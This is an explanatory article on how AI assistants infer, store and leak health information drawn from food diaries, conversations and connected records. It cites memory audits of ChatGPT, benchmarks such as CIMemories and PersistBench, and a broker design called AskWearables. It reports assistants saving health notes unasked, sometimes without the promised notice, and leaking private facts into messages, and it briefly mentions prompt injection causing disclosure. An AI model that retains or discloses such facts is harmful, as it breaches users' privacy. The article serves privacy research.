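The rest of the profile might add a clue that is ten times as common among people with the condition, such as a supplement that half of them take, compared with 5% of everyone else.

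| Invented example | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| People who show the food pattern | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| People who show the pattern and take the supplement | 60 | About 15 | 80% |

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the clues = odds before × (how many times likelier each clue is among people with the condition)

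Here that gives (2/98) × 20 × 10, or about 4.1 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

Two clues turned a remote possibility into a probable diagnosis, and a long diary contains hundreds of potential clues. But the multiplication only works if the clues are independent. This means that, both among people with the condition and among people without it, those who show one clue are no more likely than the rest to show the other. Gluten-free bread and gluten-free pasta are not independent evidence of coeliac disease, because people who avoid gluten for any reason will probably buy both. A model that counts them separately will greatly overestimate the probability of the disease.

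Even at 80%, a company that acted on the inference would be wrong about one in five people who show both clues. It would also miss 140 of the 200 people who have the condition, because they don't show both.

### What language models change

Before language models, someone who wanted to infer diabetes from shopping had to train a model on a large set of customers whose health they already knew, then start again for the next trait. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a language model and needed known answers only to check its results. It matched the trained model on diabetes and was worse on alcohol and cigarettes, so its main advantage was convenience rather than accuracy. Anyone who can type a question can now attempt the inference, even for traits that nobody has thought to build a model for.

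Mitsuhashi and colleagues also estimate that a commercial model could read one customer's history for between a tenth of a cent and one cent. To reduce that cost, they had their model interpret each common purchase pattern once and applied the result to every customer who matched it. A large Japanese bank uses a version of this system, based on payments, to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing with about 50,000 patterns. The researchers left sexual orientation out of the system on ethical grounds, not because of a technical limit.

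Their test used a fairly small model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally infer personal traits more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, though not always. Models can also infer traits from indirect evidence. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini received only the adverts that people had seen online. It chose the right age group 41% of the time, about twice as often as a method that always picked the most common group, and it was better than human judges at inferring employment and education.

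In a more recent experiment, reported in *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the stored memories of invented users and asked them to answer routine messages, such as a hotel booking or a dinner invitation. Another language model then read only the reply and guessed the user's private traits, without a list to choose from. Clues included low-salt meals for high blood pressure, fully cooked food for pregnancy, and avoiding garlic and onion for irritable bowel syndrome.

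When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the replies, the guesser's first answer was right in 35.8% of cases, after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. They counted a case as a success if any of five replies revealed the trait. When they removed the name of each condition from the memories and left only details such as insulin and glucose monitors, the figure fell only to 30.3%. Deleting the word "diabetes" from Dana's profile would therefore do little to hide her condition if her meals and supplies stayed in it.

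### Whether assistants act on what nobody told them

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant adapts its advice to traits that the user has never stated. The benchmark pairs each of its 1,936 questions with a long history of conversations. At least one of these conversations implies the relevant trait, and the researchers deliberately chose revealing conversations about unrelated subjects.

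In one case, a user planning a trip to Italy mentioned avoiding creamy sauces and asked about dairy-free coffee. The user later asked for a quick breakfast that is gentle on the stomach. When Gemini received the earlier conversation, it suggested oatmeal with water or plant milk, which suits the user's unstated lactose intolerance. In another case, a user mentioned the dome of their neighbourhood masjid (a mosque) and later asked for interesting tacos. Gemini suggested beer batter, which many Muslims avoid because it is made with alcohol.

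The researchers tested four models under several conditions. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers that suited the user.

| Unstated trait | No earlier conversation | Only the revealing conversation | Trait stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11–38% | 42–66% | 99–100% |
| Health condition | 70–76% | 79–88% | 98–100% |
| Location | 8–11% | 73–95% | 99–100% |

Location improved most, because without any history the models usually assumed the user lived in America or another Western country. Health improved least, because cautious general advice already suited most conditions. The religion figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 91 questions.

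The models did much worse when they had to find the clue themselves. With a history of 50 conversations, 49% to 57% of all answers suited the user, compared with 43% to 47% with no history. The search tools that many assistants use to retrieve old conversations did even worse. On the questions about religion, age and location, they placed the revealing conversation in their top five results at most about 3% of the time.

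This offers Dana some protection from an assistant that happens to infer her religion, but not from someone who asks the assistant about it directly. LUCid measures whether an answer suits the user, not whether the model could identify the trait. A model might recognise that a user is Muslim and still fail to rule out the beer, or it might suggest a vegetable taco, which suits a Muslim user, without recognising the user's religion. The four models were small or mid-sized versions from late 2025 and early 2026, and today's best would probably do better.

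### Harm from right and wrong guesses

A correct inference can harm someone by revealing a fact they had chosen not to share. If an assistant starts suggesting pregnancy-safe recipes on a shared kitchen tablet, the rest of the family may learn of a pregnancy before the user has told anyone. This is a breach in Nissenbaum's sense whether or not the law counts a food diary as health data. The user can hardly prevent it, because no single meal she logged was a secret.

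Wrong inferences cause different problems. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system inferred from one baby-registry purchase that the buyer's friend or relative had recently had a child. A cruder system might have inferred that the buyer was pregnant and sent nappy adverts to someone who had just had a miscarriage. An assistant that mistakes Dana's fasting for an eating disorder might refuse to give her the carbohydrate counts she needs for her diabetes. If it wrongly infers that she has coeliac disease, she may give up foods unnecessarily.

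Dana can correct a wrong entry in her list of medicines because she can see it. An inference that only affects the assistant's answers is much harder to notice, let alone dispute. Models are also more likely to misinterpret the habits of people with unusual diets, shared kitchens or minority customs. An assistant that needs to know about a condition should therefore ask, as the assistant in Wu and colleagues' study did, and not treat its guess as a fact.

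### Why removing the name is not enough

Companies and researchers often remove names before they share or analyse personal data, but removing the name from a long food diary may not hide whose it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collection holds a million unnamed diaries and a colleague remembers what Dana had for lunch on four particular days. If each lunch matches one diary in 50, about 20,000 diaries fit the first day, 400 fit the first two and eight fit the first three. The fourth day will probably leave only Dana's diary, and the colleague can then read everything else in it.

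Studies of purchases suggest that this is realistic. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, examined three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and found that the place and time of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. *Reidentification Risk in Panel Data* uses data closer to food diaries, covering 15 categories of frequently bought consumer goods. It finds that 17% to 94% of shoppers, depending on the category, were at high risk of re-identification from their purchase histories.

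One reasonable objection to such figures is that a record can be unique without being identifiable, since attaching a name to it also takes outside knowledge about the person. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) argues that the credit card result reflects poor anonymisation, and recommends k-anonymity. Under this standard, the data's owner makes the details an outsider might know less specific until every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those details. For example, "Lentil soup at 12:40 on Tuesday 3 March" might become "soup, spring".

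Blurring a diary that much works, but leaves it of little use for dietary advice. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) found the same problem in patient records without names, where making the data less precise made re-identification gradually harder "at a substantial cost to utility".

None of these studies measured the risk for food diaries directly, but it is probably higher because diaries are long and people eat the same things repeatedly. In *Characterizing and Predicting Repeat Food Consumption Behavior for Just-in-Time Interventions* (2019), which used MyFitnessPal data, the average user had about 350 entries but only 115 different foods. Someone with a named diary from one year could therefore look for the same habits in an unnamed diary from the next.

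Linking a food diary to its owner's profile sometimes requires no matching. *Does Journaling Encourage Healthier Choices?* (2018) used the public diaries of 9,896 MyFitnessPal users, 8,794 of whom also had accessible profile pages.

Notes and photographs can also reveal who kept the diary. Software can delete Dana's name from a caption, but *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that such tools are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city. Dana's colleagues would still know whose lunch it was from a caption like "soup after the late shift, opposite the cathedral", even though it contains no name.

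## How do conversations and records become a stored health profile?

Dana mentioned her diabetes, her fasts and her grocery budget in passing while asking about other things, and the assistant's memory kept them. Her profile can therefore grow for months without her filling in a form or adding anything to it on purpose.

### From a message to a saved note

ChatGPT's older form of memory, which some users still have, works roughly like this:

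1. Dana writes that she is diabetic and always tired by three, and asks for cheap lunch ideas.
2. The model answers her. It may also write a short note, such as "User has diabetes and wants cheap lunches that give her more energy", and send it to a program called the bio tool.
3. The tool saves the note to her account.
4. Weeks later, Dana starts a new conversation about a birthday dinner, and the software adds her saved notes to the context.
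5. The model suggests a dinner with less sugar, although she hasn't mentioned diabetes this time.

Because the model writes the saved note in its own words, it can add an interpretation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day. He had only asked for meals, but ChatGPT saved a note that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet, which was a reasonable guess.

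Stored facts can also improve later advice. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a user recalls that a nurse recommended four vaccinations before a trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of laboratory results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

### From a list of notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI launched these saved memories in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about a newer design, ChatGPT saved them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The memories also became outdated, so a user might still get restaurant suggestions for Singapore after flying home.

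In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past conversations and combines what it finds into one picture of the user. At first it only supplemented the saved notes. The version released in June 2026 was good enough to replace them, and a roughly fivefold cut in the computing it needs let OpenAI start offering it on free plans. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September the list of notes was no longer the default, though users could switch back to it.

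A background process could combine details from several of Dana's conversations to reveal something that no single message states. If she mentions skipping lunch in one conversation and an evening prayer in another, the process could infer that she is fasting for religious reasons. In the LUCid experiments described earlier, search tools rarely found the one old conversation that revealed a user's religion. A background process might do better because it can read everything in advance, but OpenAI has not published a test of this.

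Users also see less of what ChatGPT holds, because the new system shows them a summary, while the older one showed each note. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may therefore still remember Dana's diabetes even if her summary doesn't mention it.

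Some users disliked losing the list for practical reasons. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they had used the saved notes to configure ChatGPT and calls the change "really disruptive".

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries facts from one conversation to the next, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. For example, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. These are sensible tests of usefulness, but an assistant could pass all of them while keeping a diagnosis that the user would rather it forgot.

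### What 80 people's memories contained

When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it told Axios that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI repeated this in the help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* as late as September 2026. Its main help page on memory now warns instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

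Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, to check what it had saved about them. The users exercised their right under EU law to obtain a copy of their data, then donated it to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of them, 2,050 in total.

To find out whether a user had asked for a note, the researchers searched the message just before it for words and phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". They found at least one of these before 84 notes. The other 96% of notes had no detectable request. OpenAI's documentation already allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, so this figure alone doesn't contradict it.

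The health notes are harder to reconcile with the company's statements. About 4% of all notes contained health information, and 35% of participants had at least one such note. That 35% is probably a share of the 65 people with memories, or about 23 people, because Dash and colleagues also found personal data in the notes of 91% of participants, which would be impossible if they had counted all 80. They don't report how many health notes followed a request, but most probably did not, since there were only 84 requests on all subjects combined. GPT-4o labelled the notes, and its labels for personal data matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on average, so all these shares are approximate.

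ChatGPT tended to save lasting facts. About half the notes it saved included something about the user's state of mind. Of those, 73% recorded a wish or goal and 14% recorded emotions. A goal such as losing weight is useful to a food assistant, but it would also be useful to an advertiser.

The researchers then trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-writing, partly to build a tool that rewrites questions to reveal less. When they ran these models on both the messages ChatGPT had used and those it had skipped, the share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This gives some idea of what a system that reads whole conversations might add, although dreaming may select facts quite differently.

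### A larger study in four countries

Zaman and Hoque studied 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The data end in February 2026, so they too cover the older saved notes. Llama 3.3, a language model, classified 21% of the conversations as containing personal health data. In about two-fifths of those conversations, the main disclosure was age, gender or occupation, given to explain a health question. Diet, exercise, sleep and supplements accounted for about a quarter, and symptoms for 16%.

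Two of the labelling rules affect these results. The model had to attribute any symptom, drug or laboratory result to the user unless the user said otherwise. Someone who looked up metformin for a neighbour could count as disclosing their own treatment, so the 21% may be too high. The rules also classed diet as low risk, so the restrictive kidney diet described earlier would rank as lower risk than a headache, although it reveals much more.

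The study also covered 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 users. To check whether users had asked ChatGPT to save each entry, Zaman and Hoque searched the message before it for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They allowed for typing errors such as "remeber this" by accepting phrases at least 80% similar to one on their list, measured by how many letters would have to change. They chose 80% after reading 200 messages, because a lower threshold caught questions like "do you remember the news?" and a higher one missed obvious typing errors. By this test, users had requested 4.64% of the entries and ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% unasked.

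Word searches of this kind count some messages that aren't requests to save information and miss some that are. They can count "How should I store insulin?", which contains a trigger word but doesn't ask ChatGPT to save anything, and miss "From now on, only nut-free recipes", which is a request but may contain no phrase on the list. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label what appear to be the same users' memories and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of them. The true share is uncertain, but all three analyses found that users had asked ChatGPT to save very few of these memories.

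Users may not have noticed most of these memories being saved either. In Zaman and Hoque's own tests, ChatGPT did not always show a notice when it saved a memory, although OpenAI tells users that it does.

Garimella considered about 65% of the memories mundane, such as a preference for short answers. But 23 contained medical records, and the ones Garimella checked included details like the names and doses of a person's psychiatric drugs. Another 703, from 205 users, identified someone other than the user, such as a child or spouse. If Dana asks what her father should eat after his heart attack, part of his medical history could be stored in her profile without his knowledge.

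### Does memory concentrate the risk?

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory keeps a disproportionate share of the most sensitive health facts. Their own figures give this little support.

| Measure | Conversations | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or extreme risk | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Rated above "no risk" | 21% | 18% |
| Labelled as a health disclosure | 21% | 41% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.0% | 4.3% |
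| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of everything | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The high-risk share is almost the same in conversations and memories. Among health disclosures, symptoms and stigmatised conditions (which include mental illness, HIV and addiction) each make up a smaller share in memories than in conversations. Overall, the share for stigmatised conditions is about the same in both.

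The 41% figure is the only one suggesting that memory is richer in health data, and it conflicts with the risk scores. The model gave 82% of the memories the lowest score, which the rules reserve for text with no personal health data. At least 1,608 memories must therefore have been counted as health disclosures but scored as containing no personal health data. This is probably because the largest category covers age, gender and occupation, so the model may have put notes like "User is a teacher" there even when they had nothing to do with health.

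Patient numbers and the names of hospitals or doctors make up a larger share of all memories than of all conversations, but those figures depend on the same unreliable labels.

A better argument for concentration rests on the whole file instead of the average note. Garimella counted 12,112 notes, or about 16 per person. Zaman and Hoque counted 7,051 entries, probably because they grouped notes by conversation. A stranger with access to Dana's account would need hours to read all her conversations but could read 16 notes in a minute. Garimella also had a model assess the combined notes of each of the 577 users who had at least three. It rated 83% of these users at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. These are the model's estimates, since nobody tried to identify the users.

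Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT can turn a passing symptom into a lasting trait when it saves it. For example, someone describes a cough and a fever to decide whether to see a doctor that week. ChatGPT saves this as "User experiences a persistent dry cough", without the date or the reason the person mentioned it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the user shared the symptom to solve one problem, and ChatGPT may use it in unrelated conversations.

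The study doesn't show how often ChatGPT turns symptoms into traits, because Zaman and Hoque did not count these cases and their examples are rewritten versions of real notes, with details invented to protect the users. The falling share of symptoms suggests that ChatGPT leaves most of them out, which fits Dash and colleagues' finding that it tends to save lasting facts. The symptoms it does keep are a problem because they then look like lasting facts too.

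Researchers can't easily check whether dreaming has improved this. Both audits depended on the files that users can export from ChatGPT, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, those files no longer include memories.

### Why OpenAI gave up the separate health space

For a few months, ChatGPT had a design that would have limited some of this. The version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI announced in January stored its memories separately. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to answer a health question, but it could not use anything from the health space in an ordinary chat. If Dana raised a health question outside the health space, ChatGPT would suggest moving there.

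This protected her privacy but made her somewhat less safe, because the assistant could not take account of an allergy recorded in the health space when she asked for a recipe in an ordinary chat. In July, OpenAI let users apply their connected data in any conversation, using food allergies as an example. Its main evidence for the change was that more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside the health space, and it concluded that moving there "added an unnecessary step".

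That figure shows that people often didn't use the space, but not why. Some may have found it inconvenient, while others may not have thought of a question about supper as a health question. Either way, most of their health conversations never had the space's protections. OpenAI could have responded by keeping health memories separate wherever the conversation took place.

The allergy example justifies only part of the change. To leave out the walnuts, ChatGPT has to look up Dana's allergy when she asks for a recipe. The July design also lets it save memories from her conversations about blood tests and use them in every other chat, which the recipe doesn't require.

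Users can still separate their health chats from other conversations. OpenAI keeps early users' old health chats in a project, which is a folder of related conversations, and memories made in that project stay there. Other users can create a project for health questions and restrict its memory in the same way. But this only helps people who know about the option and remember to ask their health questions inside the project.

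### What happens to a laboratory result

Suppose Dana's hospital posts a new HbA1c result and ChatGPT syncs it. OpenAI then holds a copy. OpenAI says it does not create memories directly from synced data, so if Dana never discusses the result, it should stay out of ChatGPT's memory of her.

Then she asks whether her blood sugar is getting worse. The software fetches the result, and the reply probably quotes it, which puts a second copy in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), conversations that use connected records can create memories, so ChatGPT might save that her HbA1c has risen and that she wants to eat fewer carbohydrates. Neither the notice nor the help page rules out saving facts that first came from the record.

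| Where the result is now | How it got there | What happens after the next blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Synced record | Automatic feed from the hospital | The new result arrives at the next sync |
| Conversation | The reply quoted it | The old text stays as it was |
| Memory | ChatGPT saved it from the conversation | The old fact may remain until ChatGPT or Dana changes it |

The promise about synced data is therefore accurate but narrow. It covers only results that Dana doesn't ask about, and asking about her records is the main reason to connect them. If she later disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced copy but not the conversation.

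### Old and mistaken entries

When the same fact is stored in several places, the copies can conflict. If Dana's blood sugar improves by the autumn, her record will include the better result, but a note from the spring may still describe her diabetes as poorly controlled. The model might then receive both and have to determine which is current.

Dreaming should help with some of this. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This works well for facts with an end date, such as a religious fast or a course of antibiotics, but less well for a stomach complaint, because it has no set end date and few people tell a chatbot when they feel better.

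Other notes are wrong from the start. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each note with the user's earlier messages and memories. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two figures are probably a little too high, because GPT-4o had no access to uploaded files and so gave lower ratings to notes that ChatGPT had based on them.

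Some of the weak notes recorded a request as a preference. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is harmless for music, but if Dana asked for gluten-free recipes for a dinner guest, the same error could produce a note that Dana avoids gluten. OpenAI recommends using a separate account or project for questions about somebody else's records, but few people are likely to set one up before asking about a parent's pills.

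An error might also spread from one note to the next. The wording of 70% of notes overlapped with the current conversation and the memories already saved from it. When Dash and colleagues also compared the notes with memories from the user's past conversations, the share rose to 84%, which they interpret as a sign that old notes may shape new ones. This evidence is weak, because adding more text to the comparison gives more words to match and would have raised the share anyway.

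### Memory in Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Other companies handle health information differently, and their designs have also changed quickly. Zaman and Hoque write that users mostly manage Claude's memory themselves, but this is no longer correct.

| Assistant | How it remembers | Health facts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Builds a summary in the background; some users can return to the older list | Can enter memory if the user shares them |
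| Claude | Saves topics during the conversation | Stay out of memory unless the user opts in |
| Gemini | Keeps facts on request, uses past chats and can read connected Google apps | Can be used, but Gemini tries not to make assumptions about them unprompted |
| Copilot | Can remember past conversations | Copilot Health saves a short health profile on request |

Claude has the strictest default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced in August that Claude would save topics as people chat, but would leave out subjects such as health and religion unless users turn on a setting. The first time Claude leaves out such a fact, it shows a notice offering to turn on the setting. After that, it tells the user each time it saves something sensitive.

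The disadvantage is that allergies count as health information, so Dana would have to opt in before Claude could remember her nut allergy, and the same setting would let it remember her religion. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of a reason to opt in, since Claude can then take it into account when planning meals. Dana could delete individual topics afterwards, but she can't allow only one kind of sensitive fact in advance.

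Claude can also find health facts it never saved. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, people on paid plans can have Claude search their old conversations, a feature that is on by default. Anthropic excludes chats that used a linked financial account, but the page describes no similar exclusion for chats that used medical records. In January, the company said it does not store health data shared with Claude in long-term memory (HLTH, 2026), but that statement does not rule out Claude searching the conversation where the data was shared.

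Gemini combines several kinds of memory. Users can ask it to save information, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". It can also remember details from past chats, a setting that was on by default when Google extended it to all users in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history if they connect them. These sources hold far more than a model can process at once, so the software selects and condenses the parts that seem relevant, which Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls "context packing".

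With this feature, Gemini could learn about Dana's metformin from a pharmacy receipt in her email, even if no one saved a note about it. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about health, though it will discuss it if asked. This limits how Gemini uses the receipt but doesn't keep the receipt out of its context.

Microsoft's Copilot can also remember past conversations, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Can Now Reference Past Chats*. Copilot Health separately saves the short profile described earlier, but only when the user asks. Dana therefore has more control over this profile than over a summary written in the background, but Copilot may also keep health details she typed in past conversations.

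A profile can also move from one company to another. Google's *Make the switch* gives users a prompt to paste into their current assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers about them. They paste the summary into Gemini, which saves the details. Anthropic offers a similar import. If Dana switches this way, a mistaken note about coeliac disease could move with her, and the first company would still have a copy.

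## How can an assistant be kept from seeing or telling more than a question requires?

Dana's profile may by now include her latest HbA1c result, her fasts, her grocery budget and her father's heart disease. An assistant can mishandle a fact from this profile in two ways. Exposure happens when the software adds the fact to the model's context for a question that doesn't need it. Leakage happens when the model then repeats the fact in a reply, an email or some other action where it doesn't belong. Suppose Dana asks for a note to her landlord about a broken oven, and the software adds her whole profile to the context. That exposes the whole profile, but her diagnosis leaks only if the note mentions it, for example by saying that she needs the oven for her diabetic diet.

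When a company builds the software, it decides how much of the profile the model can see, so an auditor can measure this exposure before anything goes wrong. Leakage, or how much the model reveals unnecessarily, also depends on the model, the request and chance. The easiest design to build gives the model the whole profile and relies on it to leave out whatever doesn't belong in the answer. Researchers have tested this design repeatedly, and most models are bad at leaving that information out.

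### Messages written from a full memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, about subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. They gave language models all of a person's facts as saved memories and asked the models to write messages on that person's behalf, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. A typical message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 clearly did not belong in it.

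The researchers decided which facts belonged where by having GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people: one who guards their privacy closely, one who weighs benefits and drawbacks, and one who doesn't worry about privacy. They counted a fact as out of place only if all three said it was. Each model then wrote every message five times.

| Model | Facts that appeared at least once where they didn't belong | Needed facts included in the average message |
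|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These rates cover all subjects, not just health, but some of the leaked facts were medical. A message to a financial aid office about a change in someone's finances included the date their doctor had raised the dose of a blood pressure drug. A personal loan application included the applicant's weight loss, from 102 to 85 kilograms.

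The 25% for GPT-5 doesn't mean that a quarter of someone's facts appear in any one message. After a single task, only 0.1% of the facts had leaked. The figure rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. If a fact has a chance *p* of slipping into one message, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* independent messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the probability reaches 63% after 100 messages. Someone who uses an assistant for years will send far more than 100, and one message to the wrong person may be enough to do harm.

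### Newer models

Models released since then differ widely in how often unrelated memories distort their replies. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories and a question about another part of the user's life, then checked whether the memories distorted the reply. The median model failed in 53% of 200 cases. GPT-5.2 failed in 4%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18% and Gemini 3 Pro in about 60%.

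Everyday failure rates are probably lower, because the researchers searched for cases that would cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies went wrong. The replies also went only to the user, so if Dana asks about her tax return and the answer mentions her diabetes, the answer is clumsy but doesn't reveal her condition to anyone else.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026) ran a more serious test, a small demonstration in which Google's Gemini sent emails to other people. In total, 59 of the remembered facts tested (71%) appeared in at least one email, although the user had not mentioned them in the conversation. They included severe anaemia, an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%. This is the most direct evidence that health facts in a commercial assistant's memory can reach other people, but it covers one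 product and a limited set of facts.

Office assistants have similar problems. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found that leading models had violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% on simulated workplace tasks.

*PiSAs* (2026) tested systems that serve several users and found that clearly unrelated personal facts leaked in 1.6% of cases, compared with 53% for facts that looked relevant to the task but weren't needed. Health facts often look relevant when the subject is food. A good model can probably keep Dana's HbA1c out of a letter about her lease, but it might mention her metformin when telling a caterer about her nut allergy, even though the caterer doesn't need to know about the drug.

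### Why models filter poorly

A fact that is essential in one message may be private in another, so a model can't just learn a list of forbidden subjects. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models often identify the right subject but choose badly which facts to share about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed but also leaked 14% of those it didn't need. Similarly, a note to Dana's dietitian could describe her blood sugar correctly but also mention an old prescription for antidepressants.

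Training may contribute to oversharing, because companies train assistants to be helpful and a message that uses every available fact can look more helpful than a brief one. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that extra training for helpfulness weakened models' ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In one of its examples, a visa application mentions an inheritance dispute.

Stricter instructions help only partly. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the strict minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of the facts the recipient needed. Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones up to a point, after which size made little difference. Step-by-step reasoning before writing reduced leaks in a Qwen3 model with almost no downside. But in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the reasoning version did better than the ordinary one for the Kimi K2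 models and worse for Qwen3, so reasoning isn't a dependable remedy either.

Another option is to select memories before the model receives them, which reduces exposure as well as leakage. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories that a standard similarity score rated as close enough in meaning to the question. With a strict cutoff, unrelated memories no longer distorted any replies, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second language model to select memories worked better. Distorted replies fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

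A health assistant that selects memories by their similarity to the user's request could miss an allergy. "Something quick for supper" has little in common with "allergic to nuts", so a similarity score may well leave out the allergy, even though a safe answer depends on it.

Hostile instructions hidden in material an assistant reads can also make it disclose anything in its context. A fact that never enters the context can't leak in any of these ways, which is the argument for first limiting what the assistant sees.

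### A broker between the model and the data

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes the most developed recent design of this kind. Its three authors work for Sports Vision AI, a company in the field. Their system is a broker, software that sits between a person's wearable data and whatever assistant the person uses. The assistant can't open the record and can only send the broker a question in plain language.

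Suppose Dana slept for 5 hours 10 minutes on one night in the last week and for more than six hours on each of the other six. She asks, "Did I sleep less than six hours on any night in the last week?"

1. **The planner** is a language model that receives the question, the date, and a list of 15 measurements and eight calculations, but none of Dana's data. It turns her question into a structured request: sleep duration, these seven nights, any night under six hours. It refuses questions that the list doesn't cover.
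2. **The gate** is ordinary code, with no language model in it. It compares the request with the permission, or grant, that Dana gave this assistant. A grant fixes a purpose (such as sleep coaching or scheduling), the measurements the assistant may ask about, how far back it may look and how much detail it may receive. If sleep isn't in the grant, the gate refuses before any program reads her data.
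3. The gate then chooses the least detailed answer that will do. There are four levels: a yes or no, a rough comparison with Dana's usual pattern, exact values, and raw readings. Here a yes or no is enough.
4. **Tested code** reads the seven nights and makes the comparison. If Dana's watch and phone both recorded a night, the code uses one of them and doesn't add them together.
5. **The packet** goes to the assistant's model. It contains the answer, yes, along with notes on how recent and complete the data are. A packet at this level can hold at most 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words.
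6. **The receipt** records which assistant asked, for what purpose, and what the gate released or refused. Each receipt carries a code computed from the one before, so that later tampering with the log shows up.

The model can tell Dana that she had a short night, but it has not received the exact duration, her heart rate, her weight or her evening walks. If her permission were for scheduling, the gate would withhold exact sleep times even when the question was about them, and return something like "below usual" instead. The assistant can't obtain the exact times by claiming another purpose, because Dana fixed the purpose when she gave permission.

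A similar broker might work for food questions. Code could read Dana's allergies and conditions and return "no nuts, moderate carbohydrate", and the model could write a recipe without receiving her diagnosis. Kodathala and colleagues did not test this. Their list of measurements also omits blood glucose, which the system classes as sensitive and explicitly blocks, so the present version couldn't help Dana with the readings she most needs to understand.

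### What AskWearables gained and lost

The main test used ten invented people with 45 days of wearable data each. Most of the records had a realistic flaw, such as missing days or two devices counting the same steps. Nine models answered 100 questions under three designs. The first put the whole record in the model's context, the second gave the model open tools that could fetch any part of the record, and the third used the broker. The researchers also ran the three designs on PHIA, a set of questions about wearable data that another team wrote.

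| Result across all nine models | Whole record | Open tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the invented people | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Typical amount of health data sent to the model per question | 11,630 characters | 666 characters | 934 characters |
| Privacy runs with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Correct answers to PHIA questions the broker could handle | 56% | 55% | 50% |
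| PHIA questions outside the broker's range that the model declined | 48% | 48% | 84% |

In the main test, accuracy was 14 points higher with the broker than with the whole record. About half of that gain disappears after excluding runs in which a model ran out of its text allowance before answering, and a question about trends that was marked by a rule matching the broker's. Weaker models gained most. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% to 98%, probably because it no longer had to do the arithmetic. The strongest models had little room to improve, and Claude Fable 5.2 went from 98% to 100%.

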